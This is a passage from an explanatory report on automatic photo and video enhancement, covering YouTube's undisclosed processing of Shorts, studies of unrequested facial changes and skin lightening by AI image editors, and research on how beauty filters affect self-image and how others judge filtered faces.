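Phones and TikTok's camera change a picture before its owner posts it, but in 2025 YouTube changed some Shorts, its short vertical videos, after their creators had uploaded them. The BBC found that creases in clothes looked sharper, skin looked smoother or more textured, and ears sometimes warped, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025). The changes were often hard to spot without a side-by-side comparison.

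Creators noticed them anyway. PPC Land dates the earliest complaints to June. The musician Rick Beato thought a clip of one of his interviews looked filtered. On 14 August, another musician, Rhett Shull, published a video comparing his Shorts with the same clips on Instagram, and pointed out smoothed skin and odd-looking hair and wrinkles. The video had more than 690,000 views when Digital Camera World published *YouTube admits to applying AI processing*. Shull argued that such changes make viewers less likely to trust that what he publishes is really his, and make him trust YouTube less.

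A creator called TheMrBravoShow films with a 1980s camcorder because nostalgia is a large part of his channel's appeal. In Android Authority's *Notice a weird beauty filter on Shorts?* (2025), he objects that YouTube's processing took away the camcorder look. Software designed to reduce noise and blur would treat the footage's grain and softness as faults, even though his viewers liked them.

YouTube had not notified the creators, and they could not turn the processing off. On 20 August, Rene Ritchie, who handles YouTube's relations with creators, confirmed that the company was running an experiment on selected Shorts to "unblur, denoise, and improve clarity". He compared the processing to what a modern smartphone does when it records a video.

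The comparison is technically fair, since phones also reduce noise and sharpen. But people can check their phone's output before they publish it, and they can record again or buy a different phone. Some of Shull's viewers saw a version of his video that he had not approved. Many of the clips had probably already gone through a phone's noise reduction and sharpening, so YouTube was processing them again.

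YouTube has to process every upload. It normally rescales and compresses videos so that they play at different resolutions, and balances quality against loading time (Tubefilter, 2025). Compression can also blur skin, but it is meant to keep the video as close to the upload as the file size allows, so a creator can judge the result against the original. Enhancement is meant to make the video look better than the upload, by YouTube's standard of what looks better.

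### Was YouTube's processing generative AI?

YouTube said that the processing was not generative AI. Ritchie wrote "No GenAI, no upscaling" and described the method as "traditional machine learning". YouTube spokeswoman Allison Toh told The Atlantic the same. In its report, which the AI Incident Database carries, the magazine called this a tricky statement because "generative AI" has no strict technical definition and "image enhancement technology" could mean anything. YouTube did not publish the method, so outsiders could not check whether it counted as generative AI.

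The distinction is meaningful because software that only removes noise and blur usually changes the original less than a generative editor, which can redraw a whole scene from a written instruction. Nobody showed that YouTube had done anything like that.

But even restoration software sometimes has to invent detail. Suppose two neighbouring pixels had brightness values of 100 and 140, and blur turned both into 120. Values of 140 and 100 would have given the same result, so no calculation can recover the right order from those two pixels alone. Software can leave both at 120, which looks smooth, or guess from patterns in its training examples, which looks sharper but may be wrong. This could explain why the same experiment made some skin smoother and other skin more textured, and why an ear might warp.

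The label also gives little information about consent. *YouTube's AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated* (Koskie, 2025) argues that the central problem is that neither creators nor viewers knew about the changes. The bilateral filter uses no machine learning, yet it can erase a person's freckles. What matters to that person is how much the picture changed and whether they agreed to it. YouTube's assurance mainly ruled out larger alterations, such as the one in Marie Claire's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking*. The writer's partner uploaded a photo of her to an AI platform after a joke about walking a dalmatian, and the software also enhanced her face, which neither had requested.

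### Did the promised opt-out arrive?

After weeks of criticism, Ritchie told creators that YouTube was working on an opt-out, according to TechRadar's *YouTube admits it's been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning*.

YouTube handled its next automatic enhancement more openly. On 29 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube to Use AI to Sharpen Millions of Lower-Resolution Videos* (2025), it announced that AI would raise the resolution of videos uploaded below 1080p. In *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens*, YouTube promised to keep the original files, let creators opt out, and label the enhanced version so that viewers could choose the original resolution.

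YouTube's help page *Video & audio quality enhancements* now describes a wider setting, a box marked "Let YouTube enhance visual quality" that creators can untick. The page does not mention Shorts, but it lists "increased video clarity and sharpness" and changes to brightness and colour among the possible enhancements, so the box appears to cover the kind of processing that Shull complained about.

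The setting has several restrictions:

- Creators can change it only on a computer, under the advanced channel settings in YouTube Studio.
- It applies to future uploads, so it does not restore videos that YouTube has already altered.
- One box covers all visual enhancements for the whole channel. A creator who wants higher resolution but no change of colour cannot choose that combination there.

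The page also says that some creators want their videos kept as close to the original as possible. Even so, YouTube enhances videos unless the creator opts out, and a creator who doesn't know about the setting is in much the same position as Shull was before he compared his clips. Viewers have less control. They can switch from the higher resolution back to the original, but the page describes no way for them to undo changes to brightness, colour or clarity.

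## Do generative editors change faces beyond the request?

Generative editors often make off-target changes to faces, which are changes to parts of a picture that the user did not ask to have edited. This can happen because the editor redraws the photo. In Android Authority's *Gemini's Nano Banana trimmed my beard and gave me a sunburn* (2025), the editor removed part of the reviewer's beard and reddened his skin, though he still loved the tool. Tests in 2026 found off-target changes in almost every editor they covered, and two of the tests found larger effects on people with darker skin.

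### Why the whole picture can change

A generative editor draws a new picture using the original as a guide, whereas a bilateral filter calculates each new pixel from the old ones. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how one part of Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit interprets what the photo shows, another encodes how it looks, and a third combines the two to generate the result. The editor therefore redraws the face even when the request concerns only the background.

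An instruction such as "Put her in a business suit" leaves most of the picture unspecified, including how light her skin should be and whether her freckles should stay. The original photo is strong evidence for both, but patterns in the editor's training pictures also affect the result. If the business portraits among them mostly showed light, smooth skin, the edit may make her skin lighter and smoother.

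Marking the area to edit with a mask does not necessarily protect the rest of the photo. According to OpenAI documentation quoted by a user in the forum thread *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api*, GPT Image models use the mask as guidance and may not follow its exact shape. Some of these models also have a setting for how closely to match the original, especially the face. OpenAI's *Generate images with high input fidelity* (2025) recommends the high setting for pictures with faces, but the company's developer documentation lists low as the default. An app built on such a model may produce a less faithful face because its developer left the setting unchanged.

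*PaintBench* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) measured how far unrequested changes spread when 11 editors altered pictures of simple shapes. Each task, such as recolouring a triangle, had one correct answer. The score was the number of pixels that changed by more than 5 ΔE units (a measure of colour difference) divided by the number that should have changed, so a perfect edit scored 1. The median score was between about 1 and 8, depending on the editor, when the target covered at least 6% of the picture, and between about 50 and 1,400 when it covered less than 0.1%. Editors may handle portraits differently, but requests to remove a mole or a stray hair also have very small targets.

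OpenAI says ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, is better at changing only what users ask for. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found it much better than its predecessor at keeping people and pets recognisable. Even so, OpenAI tells users in its *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* to state what must stay the same, so they have to anticipate what might go wrong.

### Counting the extra changes

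*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) is the largest test of facial editing, covering about a million images. Six generative editors changed photos of celebrities four times in a row, following requests drawn from a list of 169 hairstyles, hair colours, beards, hats, head positions and similar features.

After each edit, an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled eight features of the picture, including hair colour, hair type, beard and glasses. If the request was for red hair and stubble appeared as well, the stubble counted as an excess edit. Nair and colleagues recorded these pairs in a table with 35 rows for what the user requested and 35 columns for what changed. They also calculated a rate:

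overediting rate = excess edits / requested edits

The rate is the number of excess edits per request, so two in a series of four requests give a rate of 0.5, or 50 per 100. On average, the editors made about 25 excess edits per 100 requests. Flux-Dev, which its developers had optimised for generating pictures from scratch, raised this average a lot, with 64 to 68 per 100. The other five averaged between 14 and 28.

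Some errors recurred across editors. When asked for a bob cut, editors often also straightened the hair or turned it brown. Nair and colleagues suggest that the editors had learned to associate bob cuts with straight hair, and that training them on more varied pictures, such as pictures of curly bobs, would help.

The errors did not affect everyone equally. These are the rates for mixed series of edits on 517 photos, per 100 requests:

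| Editor | All photos | Dark-skinned men | Next-highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 24.2 | 39.0 | 21.5 |
| SeedEdit 3.0 | 25.1 | 46.4 | 35.0 |
| Kontext-Pro | 25.9 | 41.4 | 24.3 |
| Bagel-Edit | 28.4 | 42.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen-Edit | 33.2 | 52.1 | 31.6 |
| Flux-Dev | 73.0 | 101.3 | 81.1 |

Dark-skinned men had the highest rate of excess edits with every editor. Older faces usually had more than younger ones. Two of the eight features are moustaches and beards, so men's faces may have more features that can change, but this would not explain the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned men.

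The labels are a weaker point. In a check on 300 images, Gemini's labels matched human annotators' labels about 80% of the time. A mistake repeated before and after the edit doesn't count as an excess edit, because the label stays the same, but a label that changes by mistake does. If Gemini's labels changed by mistake more often for dark-skinned men, their measured rates of excess edits would be too high. This group is also small, with 95 photos of 16 men.

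Nair and colleagues also used face recognition software to measure how much the person still looked like themselves. For most editors, the similarity score averaged 22% to 33% below its starting value over the four edits, and it fell further with each one. The first drop was the largest, but part of it probably comes from how the researchers chose the starting photos. Each had to match another picture of the same celebrity very closely, so almost any change would lower the score. The continued decline is better evidence that the editors change faces. Nair and colleagues advise against series of more than three or four edits.

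Most editors preserved the likeness of men and women, and of light-skinned and dark-skinned people, about equally well. The two consistent exceptions were Qwen-Edit, which did worse with women on the 517 photos, and Flux-Dev, which did worse with dark-skinned people.

### Skin came out lighter, especially darker skin

The eight features do not include skin colour, so an editor could lighten every face without adding to its overediting rate. Seo and colleagues examined skin directly, using 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. Three editors with publicly available weights (FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit) each applied 20 prompts to every portrait, which gave 5,040 outputs.

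Half of the prompts specified an occupation, such as chief executive, surgeon or cleaner. The others specified signs of disability, age, poverty or similar circumstances. None mentioned race or skin colour. Depending on the editor, 62% to 71% of the outputs showed lighter skin than the original. The share of outputs with lighter skin was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people.

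Other features sometimes changed too. When the prompt asked for a chief executive, one Black woman's skin went from deep brown to medium tan and her hair texture changed. Apparent race shifted in 14% of the outputs for Indian people and 1% of those for white people.

Seo and colleagues chose the prompts to provoke stereotypes, so the percentages do not measure how often an ordinary request, such as a new background, would lighten someone's skin. Each racial group also had only 12 people.

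### How reliable are the lightening figures?

Two AI models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, scored the change in skin tone from 1 (much darker) to 5 (much lighter), with 3 for no change. When their scores differed by no more than one point, Seo and colleagues averaged them and rounded halves up. For larger differences, they used Gemini's score and flagged the image for human review.

This rounding inflates the lightening figures. When the two models give 3 and 4, the result is 4, which counts as lighter, but when they give 3 and 2, the result is 3, which counts as unchanged. The scoring instructions also included the race of the person in the original photo, which may have influenced the models' answers.

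For a check, 30 people rated a sample of the outputs, with three raters per image. These are the average skin tone scores for the same 500 images:

| Editor | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 3.64 | 3.22 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3.59 | 3.19 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.46 | 3.18 |

People's scores also showed lightening, but on average only about a third as much as the AI models' scores. Both sets of scores differed significantly between racial groups, in the same direction. The disparity between groups is therefore better established than the claim that most outputs were lighter.

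Neither kind of score separates changes in skin colour from changes in lighting. A prompt for a fashion model may produce bright studio light, which makes a face look lighter even if the editor has kept the skin colour. Very pale skin also has less room to get lighter. Seo and colleagues recommend adding colour measurements in future work. They describe the results as consistent with editors tending to default to white-looking faces, but they did not test the cause.

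Another experiment, on gender, is less convincing. Seo and colleagues report that two editors made people match the gender stereotype of an occupation in 84% and 86% of cases. But most of the prompts contained "he" or "she", usually whichever matched the stereotype, so the editors may have been following the pronoun.

### Describing the person in the prompt

One remedy is to specify the person's appearance in the prompt, so that less is left to the editor. Seo and colleagues had Gemini describe each person's skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive marks, then placed the description before the request. For one woman, it began with an instruction to maintain her "deep brown skin with warm undertones". The descriptions avoided racial labels, which might themselves evoke stereotypes.

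FLUX.2-dev had changed apparent race more than any other editor. Its score for that change fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for white people. The skin tone scores for these groups shifted darker by 0.72, 0.68 and 0.03 points, respectively.

The reductions in the race score are too large to be averages over all the portraits. FLUX.2-dev averaged 1.62 before the change, and the lowest possible score is 1, so its average could fall by at most 0.62. But the seven groups were almost equal in size, and their reductions average 0.87. The reductions may cover only the portraits that had changed noticeably. The method probably helps, but these figures do not show how much.

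Adding a description of the person's appearance also lowered the score for carrying out the request by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. If users have to write the descriptions, people with darker skin have the most work to do. For this reason, Seo and colleagues want editors to preserve appearance unless the user asks for a change. An app could generate the description automatically, as the researchers did, but "deep brown" covers many shades, so words alone cannot specify a person's exact skin colour.

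### Commercial editors told not to beautify

Explicitly forbidding other changes did not reliably prevent them either. Ilyosbekov (2026), in *Localize, Don't Beautify*, asked five commercial editors to preview cosmetic surgery, with a facelift-style change to the jaw and neck or a new nose shape. The prompts told the editors to avoid beauty filters, skin smoothing and wrinkle removal, and to "keep skin tone, color, exposure, and lighting identical to the input". In preliminary tests, the most common fault was general beautification, with smoother skin, brighter teeth and slightly larger eyes. In the main test, the editors still smoothed foreheads and the skin around the eyes when asked to change the jaw.

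Ilyosbekov measured the average colour change in the requested area and in a protected zone, the forehead, brows and eyes. The localization ratio compares the two:

localization ratio = ΔE_target / (ΔE_target + ΔE_off)

- **ΔE_target** is the average change in the area the user asked to edit.
- **ΔE_off** is the average change in the protected zone.

If the jaw changes by 6 units and the forehead and eyes by 3, the ratio is 6 / (6 + 3) ≈ 0.67. A ratio of 0.5 means that both areas changed equally, and 1 means that the protected zone did not change at all. For the facelift request, the medians were:

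| Editor | Localization ratio | Change in the jaw and neck (ΔE) |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 0.537 | 3.8 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 0.604 | 5.0 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Flare | 0.606 | 6.3 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst | 0.617 | 6.8 |
| FLUX 3 | 1.000 | 0.9 |

Nano Banana 2.1 changed the upper face almost as much as the jaw. FLUX 3 got a perfect ratio because it returned the photo nearly unchanged, so the ratio is meaningful only alongside the size of the requested change. FLUX 3 did carry out the nose edits, changing the nose by 7.3 units with a ratio of 0.991, which shows that an editor can make a requested change with little change elsewhere.

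### Pasting back only the edited region

Software outside the editor can enforce the limit that the prompt did not. Ilyosbekov used this method:

1. The editor returns a complete new picture.
2. Software locates facial landmarks in both pictures and lines up the new one with the original.
3. It builds a mask around the requested area, with a soft border.
4. It pastes that area onto the original photo and discards the rest of the new picture.

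For each pixel, the last step is:

result = original × (1 − w) + edit × w

The weight w is 1 well inside the mask and 0 outside it. It is 0.5 halfway across the border, so a pixel with a brightness of 160 in the original and 180 in the edit becomes 170.

Across all five editors and both requests, the median change in the protected zone fell from 3.14 to 0.04 ΔE, while the median change in the requested area fell only from 6.6 to 6.1. The median localization ratio rose from 0.682 to 0.989. This improvement is largely built into the method, since pixels outside the mask come from the original photo. An app developer can therefore protect the rest of a face without access to the model. The edit itself costs about five cents per picture.

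Pasting cannot correct anything inside the mask. If the editor lightens the jaw while reshaping it, the jaw stays lighter and may not match the cheeks. When an editor narrowed the jaw, the old outline sometimes remained faintly visible beside the new one. In early tests on profile views, the software pasted a translucent "ghost nose" onto a cheek, so Ilyosbekov's program now skips pasting when the head is turned too far. Pasting also suits only local edits. A request to show someone as a chief executive may change the clothes, pose and lighting, and the original face might not fit the new picture.

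The study used only 15 synthetic faces, based on eight invented people. Each condition had one output, so the study cannot show how much an editor's results vary between attempts. GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, one of the editors tested, also prepared the starting faces. No surgeon rated the previews, and Ilyosbekov did not compare results by skin tone.

Developers of the editors can reduce unrequested changes during generation. *SR-Edit* (2026) describes a method that estimates which region must change to meet the request and steers the rest back towards the original. It preserved more of the original picture with several editors, including Qwen-Image-Edit, while largely keeping the requested edits. *ACEdit* (2026) addresses errors that build up over a long series of edits. After ten edits, its model scored 3.85 out of 5 for avoiding unrequested changes, compared with 3.03 for the model it was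 based on. Both papers tested general pictures, so their results do not show whether these methods also reduce the differences between skin tones.

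## Do people notice, and how does it affect them?

People can easily miss a small, flattering change to their own face, because many already picture themselves as slightly better-looking than they are. Studies link deliberate use of filters to lower satisfaction with one's looks. Researchers know much less about filters that run without the user's knowledge.

### Picking the flattering version as your own face

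*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2008), by the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch, is the best-known evidence on whether people notice enhancement. They used morphing software, which blends two faces in chosen proportions, to make photos of their participants more or less attractive. Participants then had to pick the real photo from a line-up of versions of their own face, and they tended to choose one more attractive than the original. In another test, they spotted themselves among other people's faces more quickly when their picture had been made more attractive. They showed the same bias with a friend's face, but not with the face of someone they barely knew.

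University of Chicago Magazine's *Face-off* summarizes the conclusion that people see themselves as better-looking than they are. Cazzato, Ellis and Makris (2024), in *'Magic cosmetic fillers'*, note that this bias was related to measures of self-worth and probably came from automatic processes. It therefore does not seem to be deliberate vanity.

Later studies found related biases but did not repeat the experiment exactly. On a University of Basel page, Walker and Keller describe two studies from 2019 in which people judged altered pictures of themselves. Participants favoured versions that made them look more capable and assertive (agency) and warmer (communion).

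Cazzato and colleagues got a more mixed result. They blended the faces of 30 women aged 18 to 24 with those of six strangers who had had lip or cheek fillers, in steps of 20%. For each blend, the participant pressed a button to say whether it was herself or the other woman. The women leaned towards seeing themselves when the picture appeared for half a second, but shifted towards seeing the stranger when it stayed for two seconds. The pattern was associated with greater acceptance of cosmetic surgery and more worry about supposed flaws in their looks.

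Since all six strangers had fillers, the experiment cannot show whether the fillers made any difference. The researchers had also removed blemishes from the participants' photos, so even the "100% self" picture was retouched.

None of these experiments tested a phone's default settings, but Epley and Whitchurch's result suggests which changes people are likely to miss. Light smoothing alters a face in the same way that people already misremember it. A change they find unflattering, such as a green cast, should be easier to spot.

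### A preview with nothing beside it

When a beauty filter alters the live preview as well as the saved photo, users never see their unaltered face on the screen. They can only compare the preview with their memory, which is biased, or with a mirror, which reverses the face and usually shows it from a different distance and in different light.

Google's *Finding Wellbeing in Filters and Selfies* (2020) lists further obstacles to noticing enhancement. People may not know the camera's default or may forget which setting is on, and the preview does not always match the saved picture. Subtle retouching is easier to see in two still photos on the same screen, but apps rarely offer that comparison.

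Most of the people who complained about Samsung, TikTok and YouTube had some clue that the image had been altered, such as missing freckles, the hand test or a copy of the same clip on Instagram. Someone with even skin and only one phone might have no such clue, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to how many people had their faces altered.

### What happened when people slimmed their own face

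The strongest evidence on self-image comes from experiments that assign people to a filter at random, because the groups should then be alike in everything else. Reynolds (2025), in *Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others*, describes one by Makenzie Schroeder and Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz. Their 187 participants were aged 19 to 66, and most were women. They downloaded a filter app and joined one of three groups:

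- One group applied a face-slimming filter to their own face.
- Another watched a video of someone else using the slimming filter.
- The third used a filter that only changed colours.

Afterwards, everyone answered questions about their body, their wish to lose weight and their attitudes to fat people. Those who had slimmed their own face compared their real appearance with the filtered one more often than the others. They often preferred the filtered version and felt significantly worse about themselves. They also had a stronger wish to lose weight and based more of their self-worth on their looks. Watching someone else use the filter had some of the same effects, but they were weaker. Reynolds reports that anti-fat attitudes were 11% stronger among people who used the beauty filter.

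The colour filter makes this a better experiment than a comparison of filter users with non-users, since looking at yourself on a screen might be unpleasant in itself. But Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz treated a change of colour as neutral, so their result cannot show how people react when a camera lightens their skin. Participants answered soon after using the filter, and the effect may have faded within hours. They also knew the app was slimming their face, so some may have guessed what the questions about weight were for.

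### Does editing lower satisfaction, or the other way round?

Studies that follow people for months can show whether effects last, but without random assignment they are weaker evidence of cause. In *Editing selfies, eroding satisfaction*, Feng, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,160 Chinese women aged 16 to 43 three times, six months apart. They asked how often and how heavily the women edited their photos and how satisfied they were with their bodies.

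Women who edit a lot may differ from other women in many lasting ways. To deal with this, Feng and colleagues compared each woman with herself. Their model first splits every score into two parts:

score = the woman's own usual level + her deviation from it at that time

It then uses the deviations from one survey to predict those in the next. For satisfaction, in simplified form:

later satisfaction = a × current satisfaction + b × current editing + error

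All the terms in the second equation are deviations, so a negative b means that when a woman edits more than she usually does, she tends to be less satisfied than usual six months later. Feng and colleagues found values of b between −0.25 and −0.45, in standard deviations, for both the frequency and the extent of editing. They describe these effects as large.

This effect is large for this type of model but may still be modest in everyday terms. Suppose a woman's satisfaction on a five-point scale typically varies by 0.4 points around her own average. If her editing rises by one standard deviation, her predicted satisfaction at the next survey is 0.10 to 0.18 points lower.

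The evidence that dissatisfaction leads to more editing was less consistent. Satisfaction at the first survey did not significantly predict editing at the second (−0.04 for frequency and 0.07 for extent). Lower satisfaction at the second survey did predict more editing at the third, with effects of −0.15 to −0.21. Feng and colleagues conclude that editing and dissatisfaction reinforce each other, but dissatisfaction predicted editing in only one of the two six-month periods. Comparing each woman with herself also cannot rule out events that change both at once, such as a break-up, which could make someone edit more and like her body less.

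Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media*, surveyed 339 Chinese women aged 18 to 35 twice, six months apart. Anxiety about appearance predicted more use of beauty filters, more searches for beauty advice, and more attention to likes and comments later on (0.28 to 0.39), and each of these behaviors predicted more anxiety later (0.38 to 0.50). The study compares women with one another, so lasting differences between them could explain part of the result. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure a general tendency to negative feelings or overall time on social media, either of which might raise both anxiety and filter use.

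Ma and colleagues also tested whether media literacy, the ability to recognise and question edited images, protects people. They found no reliable sign that it did. In an exploratory analysis, women who feared others' judgement were even more likely to use beauty filters if their media literacy was high. The researchers want that result repeated before anyone acts on it.

Both surveys measured editing that the women knew about. A woman whose phone smooths her skin by default could truthfully report that she never edits, and the researchers would count her pictures as unaltered. This is a real possibility in China, given Douyin's built-in beauty filters. If hidden filters affect people, such mistakes would make differences between women who edit and women who don't harder to detect.

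### Filters that idealise and filters that don't

*When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* (Soman, Mishra and Chakladar, 2026) reviewed eight studies of filters, avatars and other altered images of oneself, selected from 624 database records. Only one was a stand-alone randomised experiment, a slimming-filter study whose design and results match Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's. Another report combined a survey with three experiments on virtual mirrors and make-up. In those experiments, the technology could widen the gap between how people looked and how they wanted to look, but the direction and size of the change depended on how they already felt about their appearance.

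Most of the remaining evidence comes from surveys at a single point in time. In one pair of surveys, people who used AI beauty filters more had a worse body image at that moment (a standardised effect of 0.65), more fear of others judging their looks (0.39) and lower esteem for their appearance (0.25). Such surveys cannot show whether the filter use or the dissatisfaction came first. Other results in the same review suggest that part of the link is due to dissatisfied people using filters more. People who wanted to look more like their ideal self used beauty filters more.

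For camera makers, the most useful finding is that the link between filters and self-image depends on the kind of filter and how people use it. Among 536 people who used augmented reality filters, which alter live video, self-acceptance was lower in those who used them to look ideal and higher in those who used them to show their true appearance or to turn into something else. Another study linked appearance-enhancing filters, but not "goofy" ones, to body dissatisfaction. A default that smooths skin or slims a face belongs with the idealising filters, and people can mistake the result for their own face, which they wouldn't do with added dog ears.

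Soman and colleagues reviewed only eight studies, which is little evidence, though the number is partly a result of how they searched. They required terms such as "self-discrepancy", "ideal self" or "self-concept", and their list of technologies did not include photo editing, so the search would have missed Feng and colleagues' panel. None of the eight studies measured body appreciation or any other positive form of body image, which shows a bias in what researchers ask. Researchers who look only for harm cannot find out whether some people enjoy filters and feel better for using them.

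### What Google said about hidden filters

Google is one of the few organisations to have made a claim about hidden filters specifically. In *More controls and transparency for your selfies*, the company says it ran multiple studies and consulted child and mental health experts. It concluded that photos can harm people's mental wellbeing when they don't know an app has applied a filter, because the filter quietly sets a beauty standard for them to compare themselves with. One of the most common concerns in the research was that a filter already switched on implies criticism of the user's face.

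According to Experientia's *Google’s ethnographic research on selfies*, the studies took place in the United States, Germany, India and South Korea. Ethnographic researchers observe and question people closely in their own surroundings. They can discover that users feel criticised by a default, which a questionnaire might not cover, but they can't easily measure how much a filter lowers anyone's wellbeing because they usually have no similar group without the filter for comparison.

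Google does not appear to have published the data. Its two announcements give no sample sizes, questions or comparison groups, and the figures they do give measure other things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 80% of parents said they were worried about filters | Parents' worry |
| Two-thirds of teenagers said peers had bullied them over how they looked in selfies | A harm, but one caused by other people, with or without a filter |
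| 72% of facial plastic surgeons in a US professional body saw patients in 2019 who wanted surgery to improve their selfies | The share of surgeons with at least one such patient |

The last figure comes from the American Academy of Facial Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery, not from Google's studies. It counts a surgeon with one such patient the same as a surgeon with fifty, and the patients may have disliked their unfiltered selfies.

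Google's claim is plausible, and the company acted on it by leaving face retouching off by default on its Pixel phones. But its published figures do not show that hidden filters cause harm, or how large the harm might be.

### How filtered faces look to other people

The evidence on viewers is much stronger. *What is beautiful is still good* (Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested the halo effect, the tendency to credit attractive people with other good qualities. The researchers applied a popular beauty filter to photos of 462 people of different ages and ethnic groups. Then 2,748 participants each rated ten pictures on scales from 1 to 7. No participant saw both versions of the same person or knew that half of the pictures were filtered.

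The filter raised the attractiveness score of 96.1% of the people and lowered nobody's. The share of faces that scored 5 or more rose from about 17% to about 75%. Scores for intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness rose significantly too. The size of these gains follows from the straight lines that Gulati and colleagues fitted to the scores, since such a line always passes through the average of both traits. For intelligence in the original photos, the line is:

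intelligence = 3.18 + 0.30 × attractiveness

The average attractiveness was 3.57, so the average intelligence score was 3.18 + 0.30 × 3.57 ≈ 4.25. The same calculation for the other traits gives these approximate averages:

| Trait | Original photo | With the filter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 3.57 | 5.01 | 1.44 |
| Happiness | 3.47 | 4.22 | 0.75 |
| Sociability | 3.95 | 4.68 | 0.73 |
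| Intelligence | 4.25 | 4.71 | 0.46 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.05 | 4.35 | 0.30 |

The filter raised attractiveness ratings more for middle-aged people (1.57 points on average) than for young people (1.18), and more for women than for men. Although participants found the women more attractive than the men, they rated them as less intelligent, particularly after the filter.

Gulati and colleagues suggest that filters might weaken the halo effect. In the original photos, a face that was one point more attractive scored 0.30 points higher for intelligence. In the filtered photos, the difference was only 0.12 points, perhaps because attractiveness matters less when nearly everyone looks attractive. But this depends on everyone having the filter. If one phone beautifies by default and another doesn't, the first phone's owner gets an advantage on a dating site or job profile, even though neither owner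 chose it.

The filter in this experiment reshaped the eyes, nose, chin and lips as well as smoothing the skin. A phone that only smooths skin would probably have a smaller effect. Participants also judged strangers from a single picture, and first impressions may matter less once people meet.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Gulati and colleagues hid the filter from viewers, but the studies of self-image mostly tested filters that people had chosen or that researchers had told them to use. Their results may not carry over to hidden defaults, because someone who doesn't know about a filter may take the photo as evidence of how she really looks, instead of blaming the software for the difference between the photo and the mirror.

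That could make a hidden filter more harmful if she is then disappointed by the mirror or by a picture from a friend's phone. But it could also make the filter less harmful, because a user who sees only one version of her face has less reason to compare it with the real one, as people who slimmed their own face kept doing in Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's experiment.

A randomised trial could settle this. Volunteers would use a research camera app on their own phones for a month, in one of four groups:

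| | App shows whether retouching is on | App shows nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Retouching on** | Announced filter | Hidden filter |
| **Retouching off** | Plain camera with a notice | Plain camera |

Comparing the hidden filter with the plain camera would show the effect of hidden retouching. The plain camera with a notice is included because any mention of retouching might make people think about their looks. The filter should be as strong as a real phone's default. The volunteers should include men, older people and people with a wide range of skin tones, since most existing research is on young women.

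The trial would have to be large. For a comparison of two groups, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Detecting a difference of 0.5 takes about 63 people per group, roughly what Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz had if their groups were equal. A mild default might have an effect of only 0.2, which would take 392 people per group, or 1,568 across four groups, plus extras to replace dropouts.

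Volunteers would have to agree at the start that the app might process their photos in ways the researchers would explain only at the end. They would report their body satisfaction before the trial and every week during it. At the end, the researchers would ask the volunteers whether they had noticed anything unusual, then have them pick their real face from a line-up like Epley and Whitchurch's. Finally, each volunteer would see an unretouched photo of themselves and rate their satisfaction again.

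Google's claim would have good support if the hidden-filter group chose smoother faces than the plain-camera group and were more disappointed by the unretouched photo. If the hidden-filter group chose smoother faces but were no less satisfied with the photo, the filter would have changed how they picture themselves without making them unhappy, at least within a month.

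## When is a default enhancement justified?

A default enhancement is easiest to justify when it corrects for the light or the lens, and hardest when it changes something about the person. Developers have to make that distinction without good evidence on hidden filters. They can't wait for a trial, because they have to choose some brightness and colour for every photo.

### Someone has to choose

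In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) make the best-known argument that defaults are unavoidable. They describe a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food to make customers best off, to make them as obese as possible, or at random. She could also try to give them what they would choose on their own, but if their choices depend on the order of the food, they may have no independent preference for her to follow. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that planners like her influence people whatever they do, so they should steer people towards what is good for them and leave them free to choose something else.

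An engineer who designs auto exposure has to choose how bright a face should look, because the sensor reading does not determine this. The engineer therefore cannot defend an exposure target by saying that the camera just records what is there.

But the argument doesn't show that any particular choice is a good one. The director has to pick an order, but picking the one that makes customers obese would still be wrong. Likewise, a camera needs some exposure target, but that doesn't justify keeping one that suits only light skin.

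The argument also fits some enhancements better than others. Every photo has an exposure, but a camera can take photos without slimming anyone's jaw. A developer who offers slimming must decide whether it starts on or off, but "off" works well here, and a developer who picks "on" needs a reason for slimming jaws. Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, carried a similar complaint that people tend to accept a description of a situation passively, and that the new paternalists exploit this by presenting paternalism as inevitable.

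Sunstein and Thaler's defence also depends on an easy way to opt out. YouTube's processing of Shorts had no off switch in the summer of 2025, and neither did the smoothing on the iPhone XS, so the defence does not cover them. Even where a switch exists, the phone's owner controls it, so a friend who appears in a photo can't opt out of having her skin recoloured.

### Where the judgments come from

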